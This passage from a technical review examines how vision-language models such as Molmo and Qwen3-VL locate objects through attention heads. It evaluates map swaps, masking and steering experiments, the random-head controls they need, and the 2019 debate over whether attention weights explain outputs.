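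Researchers could separate these possibilities by editing the digits while holding attention fixed. Suppose Molmo has pointed to objects 1, 2 and 3. The researcher replaces the third pair of coordinates with those of object 5 but forces the heads to keep their attention maps for object 3, because the new digits might otherwise draw attention to object 5. If the model continues with object 6, it used the digits, and if it continues with object 4, it used what the heads had read. The reverse test keeps the digits for object 3 but gives the heads the maps for object 5, so the model would continue with object 4 if it used the digits and object 6 if it used attention. If both tests identified the same source for the record, damage from the intervention would be unlikely to explain the results. Haputhanthri and colleagues report neither test.

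### The closest test, in Qwen3-VL

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* reports a similar experiment with Qwen3-VL-8B. This time the model had to list the letters inside every shape of one kind, such as every heart, in a strip of six panels. Because it wrote letters rather than coordinates, its text alone didn't give a location.

In one test, the matching shapes were in panels 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the list already contained the letters from panels 1 and 3. The researchers made a second image with the letters in panels 3 and 4 swapped. At the last written letter, they had 16 heads match against the keys of the second image while the text stayed the same. These heads locate the requested shape while the model processes the question. The model skipped to panel 6 in 84.2 per cent of cases, whereas it would have continued with panel 4 if it tracked its progress by the text alone. Random heads from the same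 layers never had this effect.

The model chooses the next letter at the comma. When the researchers stopped the comma from attending to the letter just written, the model wrote that letter again in 67.8 per cent of cases. The record in Qwen3-VL therefore depends on the written answers as well as on where the heads find those answers in the image.

The researchers also tested whether the record is a count, a set of visited panels or a position. They took the state at the comma from a run that had listed letters from panels 2 and 4, and copied it into a run that had written nothing and whose matching panels were 1, 2, 3 and 6. A count would make the model skip two matches and go to panel 3, a set of visited panels would send it to panel 1, and a position would send it to panel 6, the first match after panel 4. With the state copied from layers 13 to 18, the model behaved as if it had a count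 in 78 to 91 per cent of cases. At layer 20, it went to panel 6 in 98.4 per cent of cases, consistent with a position.

This looks like the rule that fits Molmo, but the two models appear to differ when a list is out of order. When the researchers had written in the third match and then the first, Qwen3-VL continued with the second in 95.6 per cent of lists. Under the furthest-object rule, it would have continued with the fourth. Qwen3-VL takes the nearest unwritten match, but the results of exchanging maps in Molmo seem to contradict this rule. Either the models follow different rules or the Molmo examples aren't typical.

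Molmo and Qwen3-VL also differ in what happens when researchers direct attention back to a visited object. Molmo pointed to it again. In Qwen3-VL, the researchers directed 32 image-reading heads to a panel whose letter was already in the list, and the model repeated the letter in only 0.6 per cent of cases. When they directed the heads to an unwritten match, the model followed in 88.2 per cent. When the comma couldn't attend to the written letter, the model repeated it in 97.6 per cent of cases, so the written answer prevents the repeat. The difference between the models may come from the method. In Qwen3-VL, the researchers changed the heads' queries and let the model recalculate its attention, while the map swap used in Molmo fixes the attention weights and could bypass a safeguard that works through queries and keys.

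Researchers have causally tested stopping only in Qwen3-VL. When they replaced the outputs of 64 heads at the last letter, every finished list continued and 96.8 per cent of unfinished lists stopped. With random heads, 0.2 per cent of finished lists continued and 0 per cent of unfinished lists stopped.

The position-like record also appeared in 86 to 94 per cent of cases in InternVL3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Pixtral-12B, but in only 22 per cent in the smallest Qwen3-VL model. LLaVA-OneVision-7B is the studied model closest to Molmo-7B-D because it also uses Qwen2. The researchers didn't test its record because it answered only 18.5 per cent of the list questions correctly. The results make it plausible that Molmo has a rebuilt record but don't establish that it does.

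### Training on shuffled lists

Haputhanthri and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-VL on lists in random order and compared it with the copy trained on sorted lists. They made 600 attention replacements, using three random pairs of points in each of 200 pictures of ten objects. The replacements had little effect on the model trained on random order, although it also wrote points one at a time. It counted no better than the model trained on sorted lists.

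A model can write points one at a time even if its coordinates don't follow a swapped map. Whether they do seems to depend on the order of the training lists, and the results for search heads may apply only to models that learned a fixed order.

The training objective may be one reason. If ten objects are listed in random order, the remaining eight are equally good continuations after the first two points. The best prediction for the next digit spreads its probability over the coordinates of all eight, so the network doesn't need to settle on one object in advance. The object may be chosen only when the software picks a digit, and attention may then follow that digit. In that case, the maps for A and B would be nearly the same before the first digit, and swapping them would change little.

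Other possible reasons are that shuffled training spread the location information over more heads or moved the relevant heads to other layers. Haputhanthri and colleagues don't specify which maps they replaced in this comparison, or report how closely the shuffled model's attention matches its coordinates. If the match is close, the model's heads attend to the reported object without controlling the choice; otherwise, the model may locate objects in some other way.

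The shuffled model would also be a better test of memory. In a sorted list, the model can find the next object from the furthest position it has reached. In a random list, it needs a record of every object it has visited. The researchers don't report its rate of repeated and missed objects, which would show how well it keeps this record.

### Comparison with human search

People looking for a green T can use its colour and shape to guide their attention towards likely items. Attention maps can reveal this kind of guidance, but the sorted pointing lists can't, because position determines their order. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on displays with one target and 49 distractors. About a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third its shape and a third neither. Before it learned to point, the model attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the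 target. Afterwards it attended much less to distractors and more to the target.

The researchers interpret the original pattern as interference between similar objects, but guidance by features would also produce it. They averaged attention over each type of object, so the result doesn't show whether the model attended to similar objects first. Zhang measures attention at the target's first mention in the prompt, relative to a baseline for each head. Applying this measure to a pointing model would show whether the target's features guide attention before the model writes any coordinates.

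Conspicuous items can also attract human attention, but larger shapes did not tend to come first in Qwen3-VL's lists. When the matching shapes on a canvas differed clearly in size, the model listed the larger one first in just under 50 per cent of pairs, as expected by chance.

People tend to avoid returning to places they have just inspected, which psychologists call inhibition of return. The results for written panels show that Qwen3-VL also avoids repeats, and that it does so by using its own text, which a person searching silently doesn't have. For Molmo, the only evidence is the swap examples.

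The effect of the number of objects is harder to compare. Treisman and Gelade found that each extra item added about twice as much search time when the target was absent as when it was present. Haputhanthri and colleagues instructed their pointing model to describe objects one by one and stop at the target. With 50 objects, a model that follows this instruction will write 25.5 points on average if there is one target and 50 if there is none. This is nearly the ratio that Treisman and Gelade found, but the instruction and the training lists are enough to produce it. People searching photographs don't check everything. In the eye-movement data that Zhang used, they made a median of five fixations when the object was absent.

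A more useful test is whether extra objects make it harder for the model to choose the next one. Haputhanthri and colleagues don't report how the match between attention and coordinates changes with the number of objects. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Qwen3-VL wrote 75.8 per cent of its lists without an error when given strips of ten panels with seven matches. Its most common mistake was skipping a match, in 3.2 per cent of answers, while it repeated a letter in only 0.1 per cent. A panel with a different shape lay between the last match and the next one in 71.4 per cent of skips, compared with 28.2 per cent of correct answers. When the model skipped a match, its internal state still identified the last visited panel in 92.1 per cent of cases, but the image-reading heads attended most to the correct next panel in only 25.4 per cent.

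## Masking and steering heads, and the controls these tests need

A map swap changes where heads attend while the model writes a single point. Masking and steering are blunter tests. Masking stops a set of heads from attending to the image. Researchers then measure how much worse the model does, to test whether it needs those heads for a task (necessity). Steering forces the heads to attend to one region. Researchers then check whether the answer changes to match that region, to test whether someone can control the answer by controlling where the heads attend (steerability).

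A set of heads can be steerable without being necessary. Imagine a model with ten heads that each vote for a panel of a comic strip. The model describes the panel with the most votes. When a user asks about panel 2, all ten heads vote for it. If a researcher masks six of them, the other four still vote for panel 2 and the answer stays the same, so the model doesn't need the six. If the researcher instead steers the same six heads to panel 5, the model describes panel 5, which wins by six votes to four.

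A set of heads can also be necessary without being steerable, meaning that the model needs them but they can't redirect its answer by themselves. Suppose the model now picks a panel only if it gets at least eight votes, and otherwise guesses. Masking three heads leaves panel 2 with seven votes, so the model guesses. Steering those three heads to panel 5 splits the vote seven to three, so the model guesses again.

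### How the interventions change attention

Both interventions can work on the attention logits, the scaled comparisons of queries and keys that the softmax turns into weights. Write $z_{ij}$ for a head's logit from position $i$ to position $j$, $I$ for the image tokens and $I_r$ for those in a chosen region $r$. To mask a head, Kadir and Sonntag subtract a large number $\beta$ from its logits for all image tokens. To steer it towards $r$, they change the logits as follows:

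$$\tilde z_{ij} = \begin{cases} z_{ij} + \beta & \text{if } j \in I_r \\ z_{ij} - \beta & \text{if } j \text{ is elsewhere in the image} \\ z_{ij} & \text{if } j \text{ is text} \end{cases}$$

They set $\beta$ to 10,000, the value in the code that Gandikota and Bau released. Adding $\beta$ to a logit multiplies the weight by $e^\beta$, and the softmax then rescales all the weights. The effect of a given $\beta$ therefore depends on where the head attended before. The table shows this for two imaginary heads. The picture-reading head starts with 0.10 of its attention on the chosen region, 0.30 on the rest of the image and 0.60 on text. The text-reading head starts with 0.01, 0.03 and 0.96, in the same order.

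| Strength $\beta$ | Picture-reading head, weight on the region | Text-reading head, weight on the region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At high steering strength, both heads attend only to the region, even though their logits for text haven't changed. Weak steering mainly affects heads that already attend to the picture, but strong steering also makes a head that normally attends to text attend to the picture instead.

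Masking methods also differ in how they affect what a head reads from the text. If a head puts 0.60 of its attention on the image and 0.40 on text, lowering its image logits moves all of its attention to the text, which makes its text reading two and a half times as strong. Haputhanthri and colleagues instead set the weights on image tokens to zero, which presumably leaves 0.40 on the text. Park and colleagues also use the word masking, but they set the entire head output to zero. This method, called zero ablation, also removes what the head reads from the text.

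### Masking search heads

To test whether Qwen2.5-VL depends on particular attention heads, Haputhanthri and colleagues ranked its heads by the effect of swapping their attention maps. They then masked the highest-ranked heads and measured accuracy on 100 examples. As controls, they masked equal numbers of the lowest-ranked heads and of random heads. Accuracy dropped substantially when they masked even a few of the top heads, but changed little with either control.

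This is direct evidence that the model needs its search heads, though a test of this size would clearly show only a large effect. When accuracy is around 50 per cent, two separate samples of 100 examples have to differ by about 14 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A masking test can use the same examples in both conditions, which usually makes smaller differences detectable.

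The researchers don't report drawing the random heads from the same layers as the search heads. In Molmo the search heads are all in layer 19, so a random set would consist almost entirely of heads from other layers. Masking the search heads may then do more harm only because layer 19 matters more than other layers. Random heads from the same layer would rule this out, but a single layer may not have enough of them. With 28 heads in a layer, an equal-sized control set that excludes the heads under test is possible only if no more than 14 heads are being tested.

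Researchers would learn more about search from the types of errors the masked model makes than from the size of the drop in accuracy. If the model still points to real objects but skips or repeats some, the masked heads probably help it choose the next object. If it points to empty background, they may instead help it turn a location into digits.

### Removing visual retrieval heads

Park and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments on visual retrieval heads, which they had selected by how much each head attended to the described object during the answer. They tested eleven VLMs built on eight families of language models. In each VLM, they zero-ablated the 20 highest-scoring heads and asked for bounding boxes around objects from RefCOCO. They counted a box as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half of the area the two boxes covered in total.

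Accuracy fell by 56 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. The paper's abstract gives the largest drop as 80 points, but its results for InternVL3-8B show a fall from 93.6 to 8.8 per cent. Removing 20 random heads never lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the four models the researchers studied most closely.

| Model | No heads removed | Top 5 removed | Top 10 removed | Top 20 removed | 20 random heads removed |
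|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 79.3 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 84.1 | 33.4 | 20.4 | 91.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 50.7 | 12.4 | 8.8 | 92.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 83.6 | 64.5 | 32.1 | 88.9 |

When Qwen2.5-VL failed after losing these heads, it nearly always wrote a well-formed box in the wrong place. This shows that the model could still produce orderly text, but it is weaker evidence that the heads deal only with location. Brackets and commas are much easier to predict than digits, so a moderately damaged model would probably get the digits wrong first.

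The same heads also mattered when the model didn't have to write a box. Park and colleagues removed the heads they had found with RefCOCO while four models answered questions from seven other benchmarks. Accuracy fell in all 28 cases, by 9.4 to 41.3 points. On Spatial457, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes, Qwen2.5-VL dropped from 68.2 to 36.0 per cent, compared with 67.2 when random heads were removed. On CountBenchQA, a counting test, it dropped from 83.9 to 61.5 per cent, compared with 84.1 when random heads were removed. The altered models still wrote fluently. In one example, the intact model correctly called a bicycle purple, while the altered one answered that the bicycle wasn't clearly visible.

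Some of these losses may have little to do with vision. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 23.5 points on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions with diagrams. When Kadir and Sonntag turned 40 MathVista questions that the model had already solved into multiple-choice questions with four options, it scored 82.5 per cent with the real image and 85.0 per cent with a blank grey one. If it can also answer many of the original questions from the text alone, losing visual information wouldn't explain the whole drop.

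Kadir and Sonntag also tested attention to the image and attention to the text separately, in a set of 100 heads that they had found from the words of referring questions. On questions that the model could answer from the text alone, blocking the heads' attention to the image made no difference, while blocking their attention to the text lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.645. Heads that locate objects can therefore also carry text information that the model needs, and zero ablation removes both functions.

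Random heads from the whole model are also a lenient control, because most of them are in different layers from the heads being tested. All 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's visual retrieval heads for RefCOCO are in layers 14 to 19, but only about four of 20 heads drawn evenly from the rest of the model would be. Seven of the retrieval heads are in layer 19, which is also the layer number of Molmo's search heads. This may not be a coincidence, since the two models have similar language models, but the two research groups may number layers differently. Comparing Qwen2.5-VL's retrieval heads and search heads one by one would show whether they are the same heads.

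Park and colleagues also tested whether heads found in one model mattered in another built on the same language model. Removing these transferred heads did nearly as much harm as removing a model's own, and far more than removing random heads. In a pair based on Llama 3, removing the heads found in Magma-8B took LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B from 85.8 to 5.8 per cent, close to the 5.0 per cent from removing its own. Removing the heads found in LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B took Magma-8B from 68.8 to 0.0 per cent, whereas removing its own top heads left it at 7.8. These results strengthen the evidence from head overlap that the shared language model largely determines which heads are used for visual search. The Magma result also shows that a larger drop doesn't necessarily mean a method has identified the right heads more accurately.

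### Backup heads and abnormal inputs

Masking can make a head look less important than it is. Other heads may already carry the same information, as in the vote for panel 2, and some, called backup heads, may compensate when the head is masked. Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the logit of the correct answer. When a researcher masks it, a backup head in a later layer goes from adding nothing to adding 2.5, so the logit falls by only 0.5. To measure the masked head's direct effect, the researcher can hold the outputs of the later heads at their values from the normal run. To test whether heads compensate for one another, the researcher can mask them together as well as separately.

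The results for Qwen2.5-VL could reflect this kind of redundancy. Removing the top five visual retrieval heads lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, and removing the next five as well lowered it by another 69.6. The top ten may perform the same function, so that accuracy falls sharply only when too few remain. Alternatively, the heads ranked sixth to tenth may matter more than the first five. Park and colleagues found some support for this second explanation, because removing the top five heads under three other versions of their score reduced accuracy to between 56 and 63 per cent. Removing only the sixth to tenth heads would help to separate the explanations. If accuracy stayed high, each group of five would be able to compensate for the loss of the other.

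Masking can also make a head look more important than it is, because it can give later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Suppose a head adds about 5 in some direction for every picture, and this amount varies by only 0.1 with the picture's content. The head carries almost no information about the picture, but later layers have learned to work with the constant 5. Zero ablation removes the constant along with the variation, so the model may fail just because the constant is missing.

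Researchers can reduce this problem by replacing the head's output with its average over many pictures, which keeps the constant. They can also replace it with the head's output from a different picture, which keeps both the constant and a normal amount of variation. Kadir and Sonntag suggest both as extensions of their own masking tests. Strong steering can create abnormal inputs too. A head that normally puts most of its attention on an attention sink adds little to the residual stream, but steering makes it add a full-sized vector read from the picture.

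### Steering gaze heads

Gandikota and Bau steered the 100 gaze heads of Qwen3-VL-8B on 500 six-panel comic strips, made by an image generator, that they had not used to find the heads. They asked the model for the main action or event in the whole strip and steered the heads towards each of the six panels in turn, which gave 3,000 answers. The answer matched the chosen panel in 83.1 per cent of cases, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance. Steering 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6 per cent. Steering all 1,152 heads gave only 0.9 per cent, because the model could no longer write coherent text.

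Accuracy depended on the number of heads steered. With ten gaze heads it was 45.3 per cent, and increasing the number from 100 to 150 lowered it to 75.6 per cent. The researchers also steered the localization heads and image heads they had found in the same model. Accuracy was only 24.3 per cent with ten localization heads and 10.0 per cent with ten image heads. With 100 heads, the figures rose to 60.2 and 69.0 per cent, so a large enough set of picture-reading heads can steer the answer fairly well even if the researchers did not select them for following a target.

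The researchers could also redirect a description while the model was writing it, by changing the target panel every 50 tokens. The order of the targets never began with the first panel, and it had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the order in which the model described the panels. The model still numbered its descriptions one, two, three, whichever panels it was describing, so in this experiment the heads controlled what the model described but not how it numbered its list.

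Steering also worked on ordinary photographs. When the researchers steered the gaze heads to an object's bounding box and asked for the main object in that part of the image, the model named the right type of object in 76.5 per cent of cases, compared with 25.9 per cent when they steered random heads. Accuracy was highest for large objects, at 80.3 per cent. Steering random heads also reached 36.6 per cent for large objects, probably because the model tends to name them anyway.

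Another language model, Claude Sonnet, saw each comic strip with the answer about it and picked the panel that best matched the answer. Gandikota and Bau counted an answer as a miss if it was incoherent or almost identical to the answer without steering. Because almost identical answers count as misses, heads that have no effect on the answer score close to zero, not the 16.7 per cent expected by chance. In Qwen3-VL-2B, for example, random heads scored 1.3 per cent. Comparing gaze heads with this control therefore slightly exaggerates the advantage of the gaze heads.

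Kadir and Sonntag report that the judge in the released code must pick a panel for every answer, which conflicts with the paper's rule about incoherent answers. Such a judge would be right about a sixth of the time by chance when the answer was gibberish. Steering all heads gave 0.9 per cent, far below that, so the published figures seem to follow the paper's rule. Even if they didn't, chance couldn't account for most of the 83.1 per cent.

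The choice of random heads is a bigger concern. Gandikota and Bau also drew them from the half of the model's heads with the lowest gaze scores, meaning those that attended least to the panel in question. This control still reached 38.6 per cent, more than twice chance. The gaze heads did far better, but heads that don't follow a target can evidently steer the answer too.

Results varied in other models. The three other sizes of Qwen3-VL, Qwen2-VL-7B, Ovis1.5-8B and InternVL3.5-8B reached 62.7 to 72.9 per cent, while LLaVA-1.5-13B reached 39.0, LLaVA-NeXT-7B 35.3 and Bunny-3B 8.3. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the number of heads that worked best in each model. Bunny and Ovis use the same image encoder, but it was frozen in Bunny and fine-tuned in Ovis. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that gaze heads develop only when the encoder is trained along with the language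 model, though the two models also differ in other ways.

A model that is hard to steer may still have specialised visual heads. Steering through gaze heads barely worked in one LLaVA-NeXT model, but zero ablation of 20 heads almost eliminated correct boxes in a related model, LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B. The two variants use different language models, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that heads can be necessary in a model family where steering largely fails.

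### Testing many random sets

Kadir and Sonntag tested masking and steering on the same sets of heads. Each set contained the top 100 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B under one of their twelve scoring settings, including the setting that defines gaze heads. In both tests, the model chose one of four letters, and they read the letters' probabilities directly, so they needed no judge.

For steering, they showed a two-by-two grid of photographs, with each answer option describing one photograph. They steered the heads once to the photograph for the correct letter $c$ and once to that of a wrong letter $d$. Their contrastive evidence-region steering score (CERS) is the average difference:

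$$\mathrm{CERS}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(c \mid S \to c) - P(c \mid S \to d)\big]$$

If the correct letter $c$ has a probability of 0.70 when the heads attend to its photograph and 0.40 when they attend to the other one, the difference is 0.30. The subtraction cancels any existing bias toward $c$ and any harm from steering that is the same in both directions.

For masking, they asked which of four things a single photograph showed. In the matched condition, one of the options was correct. In the mismatched condition, the photograph showed something that wasn't among the options. Write $P$ for the probability of the designated answer without masking and $P^S$ for its probability after masking the set $S$. The necessity contrast score (NCS) is

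$$\mathrm{NCS}(S) = \big(P_{\text{matched}} - P^S_{\text{matched}}\big) - \big(P_{\text{mismatched}} - P^S_{\text{mismatched}}\big)$$

Masking one set of heads, found from the words of referring questions, lowered the matched probability from 0.995 to 0.883 and raised the mismatched probability from 0.217 to 0.230. The score is the sum of these two changes, 0.112 + 0.013 = 0.125.

The mismatched condition is meant to cancel general damage but can't do so well, because the model is already guessing in that condition before masking. Kadir and Sonntag therefore masked several other sets of heads that they thought were most likely to cause general damage. These included 100 heads that attend strongly to the attention sink at the start of the prompt, all 96 heads of three neighbouring layers, and 400 random heads. None scored above 0.025. The 100 heads that attend most to images in general scored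 −0.002, so a model may depend little on heads that attend heavily to pictures.

Their main control was layer-matched random sets. For each discovered set, they drew 20 random sets that matched its number of heads in each layer and excluded the discovered heads. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the discovered set, the p-value is $(b+1)/(R+1)$. With 20 random sets, the p-value can't go below 1/21, or about 0.048, which is too high for testing twelve settings. So they drew 250 random sets for each of the two settings that combine referring questions with attention from the question's words.

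The table gives the scores for all twelve settings. The numbers in brackets in the steering columns are the averages for the random sets. For necessity, the averages for the random sets were all within 0.005 of zero.

| Type of question and attention source | Necessity, comics | Necessity, photographs | Steering, comics | Steering, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, last prompt token (gaze heads) | −0.009 | −0.002 | −0.003 (−0.039) | 0.159 (0.092) |
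| Ordinal, question's words | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.139 (0.061) | 0.169 (−0.056) |
| Ordinal, generated answer | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.033 (−0.079) | 0.073 (0.025) |
| Referring, last prompt token | 0.002 | −0.002 | −0.303 (0.303) | −0.132 (0.257) |
| Referring, question's words | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.173 (−0.086) | 0.148 (0.147) |
| Referring, generated answer | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.078 (0.173) | 0.102 (0.084) |

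The two sets from the words of referring questions scored higher on necessity than all 250 of their random sets, by 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations. Only their results remained significant after correcting for the number of settings. The gaze-head setting showed no sign of necessity on either corpus. In a stricter test, the researchers stopped the heads from attending to one photograph in a grid, and compared hiding the correct photograph with hiding another. Replacing the correct photograph with grey, which removes it for every head, gave a maximum effect of 0.716. Masking the two sets from referring questions had effects of 0.381 and 0.333, while masking the gaze-head sets had effects of 0.004 and 0.001.

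However, no discovered set steered the answer significantly better than its random sets. Individual layer-matched random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, so a discovered set that scored 0.15 could look much better or much worse than random if it were compared with only one of them. The published tests of gaze heads and visual retrieval heads each used a single random draw for their main comparison.

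Such a wide spread also makes real differences hard to detect. The comic-strip set from the words of referring questions scored 0.26 higher than the average of its random sets. But the confidence interval for that average implies a standard deviation of about 0.19 among the individual random sets, so a few of them would often score as high by chance. The result therefore doesn't show that discovered and random heads steer equally well.

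It also doesn't overturn the 83.1 per cent result for gaze heads, because Kadir and Sonntag used grids of photographs and a choice of letters instead of free descriptions of comic strips. But it does show why the gaze-head experiment needs more random sets. A few dozen, matched by layer, would show how unusual the gaze heads are.

The strength of the steering may be part of the explanation. Kadir and Sonntag ran a smaller pilot with a steering strength of 3 instead of 10,000. The two head sets from the words of referring questions scored 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204. Only one of the two gaze-head sets did better than its random sets. The researchers treat these results only as a hint because they used just five random sets for each comparison.

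The calculation for the two imaginary heads suggests why weak steering might separate discovered heads from random ones better. The discovered heads attended to the image three to six times as much, so weak steering shifts their attention much more. Strong steering makes every head attend to the chosen region, including heads that normally attend to text, and the outcome may then depend on what those heads pass on. This explanation is an inference, and Kadir and Sonntag found that the amount of image attention didn't predict which random sets steered well at full strength. Gandikota and Bau tried only strengths of 1 and 10. Gaze heads reached 33.2 per cent at 1 and 79.8 per cent at 10, while random heads reached 4.5 and 13.8 per cent.

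Heads in other models can be necessary without being steerable. In Gemma-4-E4B, one set of heads found from the words of ordinal questions had a necessity score of 0.402, compared with 0.070 for a random set, but a steering score of 0.000. In five further models, all 25 sets that Kadir and Sonntag found from questions' words or answers scored higher on necessity than a random set, though each was compared with only one random set. Sets found from the last prompt token had necessity scores close to zero in four of the five models. In Qwen3.5-9B, that set scored 0.223, about the same as the model's other sets, so the finding that these heads are unnecessary doesn't hold for every model.

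### Why the best attention source may depend on the task

The two studies seem to disagree about which source of attention best identifies the most necessary heads. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Park and colleagues reduced box accuracy to 20.4 per cent by removing the top 20 heads scored on attention from the answer, while removing the top 20 scored on attention from the prompt left it at 51.1 per cent. Kadir and Sonntag found the opposite with referring questions. Heads scored on attention from the question's words were several times as necessary as those scored on attention from the answer.

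The disagreement shrinks when researchers remove more heads or change the test. With 50 heads removed, Park and colleagues' prompt-based sets did slightly more damage than the answer-based sets in two of four models. In Kadir and Sonntag's stricter grid test, answer-based sets produced 25 to 37 per cent of the maximum effect and question-based sets produced 27 to 53 per cent. The methods also differ, since one study removes each head's whole output and the other removes only its attention to the image.

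A difference between the tasks could explain much of what remains. Kadir and Sonntag masked their strongest set of heads from photographs at different positions in the text. Masking the set only at the question and the answer options gave a necessity score of 0.140, at least as high as the score from masking it everywhere. Masking it only at the last position, where the model predicts the letter, gave 0.000. The model had apparently already compared the picture with the options, so it didn't need to read the picture through these heads at the last position. A bounding box requires several numbers that don't appear in the prompt, and the model may have to return to the picture as it writes them. Heads that read from the picture during the answer would then matter more for boxes than for letters. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it directly. Researchers could test it by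 giving the same model both tasks and masking the same sets of heads in the same way.

Pointing resembles writing boxes in this respect, so the finding that gaze heads were not necessary for a one-letter task is weak evidence about whether a pointing model needs such heads. Masking heads only at certain token positions could also help show when a pointing model finds its objects. If masking the search heads only while the model reads the prompt disrupts the whole list, the model probably locates several objects before it writes anything. If masking them causes damage only while the model writes coordinates, the model must still be reading from the picture for each point, although it might only be retrieving the details of an object it had already chosen.

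## What a head passes on, as opposed to where it looks

An attention head affects later layers only through the vector it adds to the residual stream. With attention weights $a_{ij}$ and input vectors $x_j$, the head adds

$$W_O\, o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\big(W_O W_V\, x_j\big)$$

An attention map shows a head's attention weights but not its matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which determine what properties of the attended tokens the head passes to later layers. The weights come from two other matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so a head can select a token by one property and pass on another.

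The difference between where a head looks and what it passes on matters particularly for location, because Molmo's language model rotates queries and keys, but not values, according to their positions in the sequence. A head can therefore use a token's position to find the token, but it can pass that position on only if the token's vector contains it.

### Two heads with the same map

In a simplified example, a picture has three image tokens, at horizontal positions 20, 50 and 80, and a red cup covers one of them. Two heads, P and C, each always place 0.90 of their attention on the cup's token and 0.05 on each of the other two. Each value is a single number, which for head P is the token's horizontal position and for head C is 1 if the token is red and 0 otherwise.

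| | Cup at 80 | Cup at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the tokens at 20, 50 and 80 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Output of head P | 75.5 | 24.5 |
| Output of head C | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The two heads have identical maps in both pictures, but later layers can work out the cup's position only from head P.

Head P's output is also the plain attention centroid of its map, so Haputhanthri and colleagues do the same calculation as a head like P when they compute a centroid. The centroid of head C follows the cup just as well, although C's output does not depend on where the cup is. A low alignment error thus shows that a researcher can work out the location from the attention weights, which later layers never receive.

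A map swap is more informative because it acts through the values. If the picture contains two red cups, at 80 and 20, moving head C's attention from one to the other leaves its output at 0.95, so the coordinates can't change. The same swap changes head P's output from 75.5 to 24.5. So if swapping a head's map shifts the coordinates, the head's output must differ between the two objects in a way that affects the digits. But if one cup is red and the other blue, the swap also changes C's output. Later heads could then use the colour to find the cup, so a successful swap doesn't rule out a head like C.

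### Whether attention weights explain an output

Researchers working on text classifiers had a related dispute in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into an answer. The tasks included judging film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions about news articles.

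Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain an answer, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word's input. The average rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the task. It rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately. They suspected that the recurrent network had lowered the correlation because it mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector.

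They also reasoned that different weights should produce a different answer. For each text, they shuffled the weights 100 times. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than a small tolerance (0.01 for classification). They often found such weights. In one negative film review, the network attended mainly to "waste", but attending to "was" gave practically the same prediction. Positive diagnoses of diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in the record were decisive.

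Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned jointly with the rest of its parameters. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained network would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists.

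Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed their own tests. In one, they gave every word equal weight. On a news classification task, this lowered the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, only from 0.964 to 0.960. The task hardly needs attention weights, so they can't explain much about its predictions. In another test, they trained complete networks to copy the original predictions using different attention weights. This worked to some extent, but the weights couldn't differ as much as when Jain and Wallace altered them separately for each text.

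They then used each network's weights to guide a simple classifier that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this classifier scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights had evidently captured which words were useful. On records of anaemia, however, the original and alternative weights did equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, meaning one that reflects how the model reached its output. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned the purpose of the debate. It argued that researchers who want to know which input tokens mattered most should use saliency methods, which are designed to measure that.

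Jain and Wallace's main objection, that other weights might give the same output, applies to averaged attention maps and head scores because both come from observation alone. The objection is much weaker against search heads, because swapping maps tests alternative weights directly, and the swap changed the coordinates. Wiegreffe and Pinter's first point then applies to the swap, since the pasted weights don't come from the head's own queries and keys at that step. This is less serious than with shuffled weights, because the same head produced the pasted map for the same picture while the model was writing another point.

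Molmo's image encoder mixes information across a whole crop, so a head that attends to the cup may pass on information about the table around it. The argument for saliency methods mostly doesn't apply to the claim about search heads, because that claim is about what a component does rather than which parts of the input mattered. It does apply when someone presents an attention map as the reason for a model's answer.

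### Pointer heads and writer heads

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, measured separately where heads attend and what their outputs contain. They gave VLMs five or six photographs with unrelated text between them and asked, for example, which of four captions described the photograph with a zebra. Only one photograph contained a zebra, but all four captions mentioned one, so the model had to find the right photograph. The researchers examined each head at the last token of the final mention of "zebra".

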